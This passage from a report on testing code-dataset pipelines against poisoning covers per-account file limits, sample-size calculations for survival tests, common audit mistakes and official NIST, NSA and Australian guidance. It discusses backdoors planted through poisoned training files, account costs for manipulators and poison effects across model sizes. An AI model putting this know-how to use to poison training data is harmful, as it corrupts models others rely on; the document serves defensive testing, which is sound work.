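| Equal weights | Training uses every file 1.8 times | 3,420 | None |
| At most 100 files per group of connected accounts | A detector links 90% of the 250 accounts | About 790 | 2% |

Stricter form rules don't help here because they remove both kinds of file at the same rate, and the builder then repeats the remaining files more often to fill the training budget.

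The group limit helps most, cutting the test files that enter the pipeline from 5,000 to 600. The 225 linked accounts can contribute only 100 files between them, and the other 25 contribute 500. But if the detector linked only half the accounts, the limit would do no better than equal weights, which need no detector and exclude no ordinary files.

The limit also makes manipulation more expensive. A manipulator who wanted 250 different files to survive would need about 279 accounts, compared with about 33 without the limit. If each account cost $2, the total would rise from $66 to $558.

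Even with the limit, training would use test files about 790 times, more than the 250 documents that were enough for one crude backdoor. A builder would probably have to combine several changes.

### How many test files to use

A small test can miss a real difference. To compare two survival rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of files needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

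The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. For a fall from 95% to 93%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

A fall to 90% takes only about 430 files per group, but a fall to 94% takes about 8,100.

By the same calculation, the smallest gap that Zhang and colleagues could reliably detect between Poison Fountain's code and GitHub's was about 2.7 points, roughly twice the gap they observed.

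The sample must be larger if several files come from the same repository. If each repository supplies *m* files, and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of files needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 files per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the builder would need about 6,400 files per group instead of 2,200. Taking one file from each repository avoids this increase.

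Matched pairs can reduce the number needed again, because only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. Suppose that in 3% of pairs only the original survives, and in 1% only the altered copy does. The gap is still two points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it with the same power.

Even if none of 300 test files survives, the true survival rate could be about 1%. A poisoner who published 100,000 such files could then expect as many as 1,000 to get through.

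### Common mistakes

Many tests use only crude poison, such as nonsense text or an obvious trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its guide to attacks on machine learning that researchers have often tested defences against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them. The warning is about attacks on finished models, but it applies equally to filters. At least one group of test files should come from someone who knows the pipeline's rules and can check files against its classifier before submitting them.

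A builder can also tune the pipeline to the test files. If the builder adjusts a cutoff until it removes every test file, the result shows only that the cutoff works on those files. The test should therefore include some files that the builder doesn't see until all the settings are fixed. These should come from a different author or generator, because new files from the same template would be too similar to the ones used for tuning.

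Removal rates mean little without a measure of how much good code the filters discard, since a filter that deletes everything also removes all the poisoned code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a useful check for this loss. The model's developers ran a standard set of web filters over technical data they had already chosen for training, to see whether the filters would discard it. Builders of a code dataset could do the same with a few thousand files that experienced programmers have reviewed.

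Some audits count the files that pass the last filter but not how often training repeats each one. In the worked example, such an audit would report 1,900 surviving test files, although training would use them 6,460 times in total.

A file that survives the pipeline won't necessarily change the model, and a small trial model may be a poor guide to whether it will. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival and made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Before further training, the poison raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 points at both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After the models were trained on clean data to follow instructions, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. A builder who tested only the smallest model could have overestimated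 the lasting effect on the largest.

### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance described here supports this kind of testing, but it is not binding and does not prescribe a method, a sample size or a pass mark.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gives high priority to analysing training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use. It gives medium priority to tracking where data came from and recording when its origin is unknown. It also recommends including adversarial samples in training and testing data, with controls on their use. Organisations may adapt or omit these recommendations.

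NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, asks builders to do the following:

- check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it digitally at that point;
- keep a record of its origin and every later change;
- clean the data before each training run.

It calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods. It says dataset curators should ideally be able to describe their filtering and provide test results as evidence that it works. Survival rates for both test files and ordinary code would be such evidence.

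The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, recommends automated scans for poisoning while new data is still in quarantine. It notes that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since publication. A repository that was already poisoned when it was published will therefore still match. The Centre also warns that comparisons are invalid if the reference data is compromised, so an auditor should check some of the supposedly clean originals.

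NIST is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile. According to the National Law Review, the draft says organisations should verify the origin and integrity of training data as rigorously as those of software and hardware. NIST's page for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026.

Some of the NSA's advice suits code poorly. For data from web crawls, the agency recommends relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. On GitHub, one operator can publish the same file from a thousand accounts, so a builder would have to count independent owners instead of copies. The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but later in 2025 Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data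 did little to stop their backdoor.
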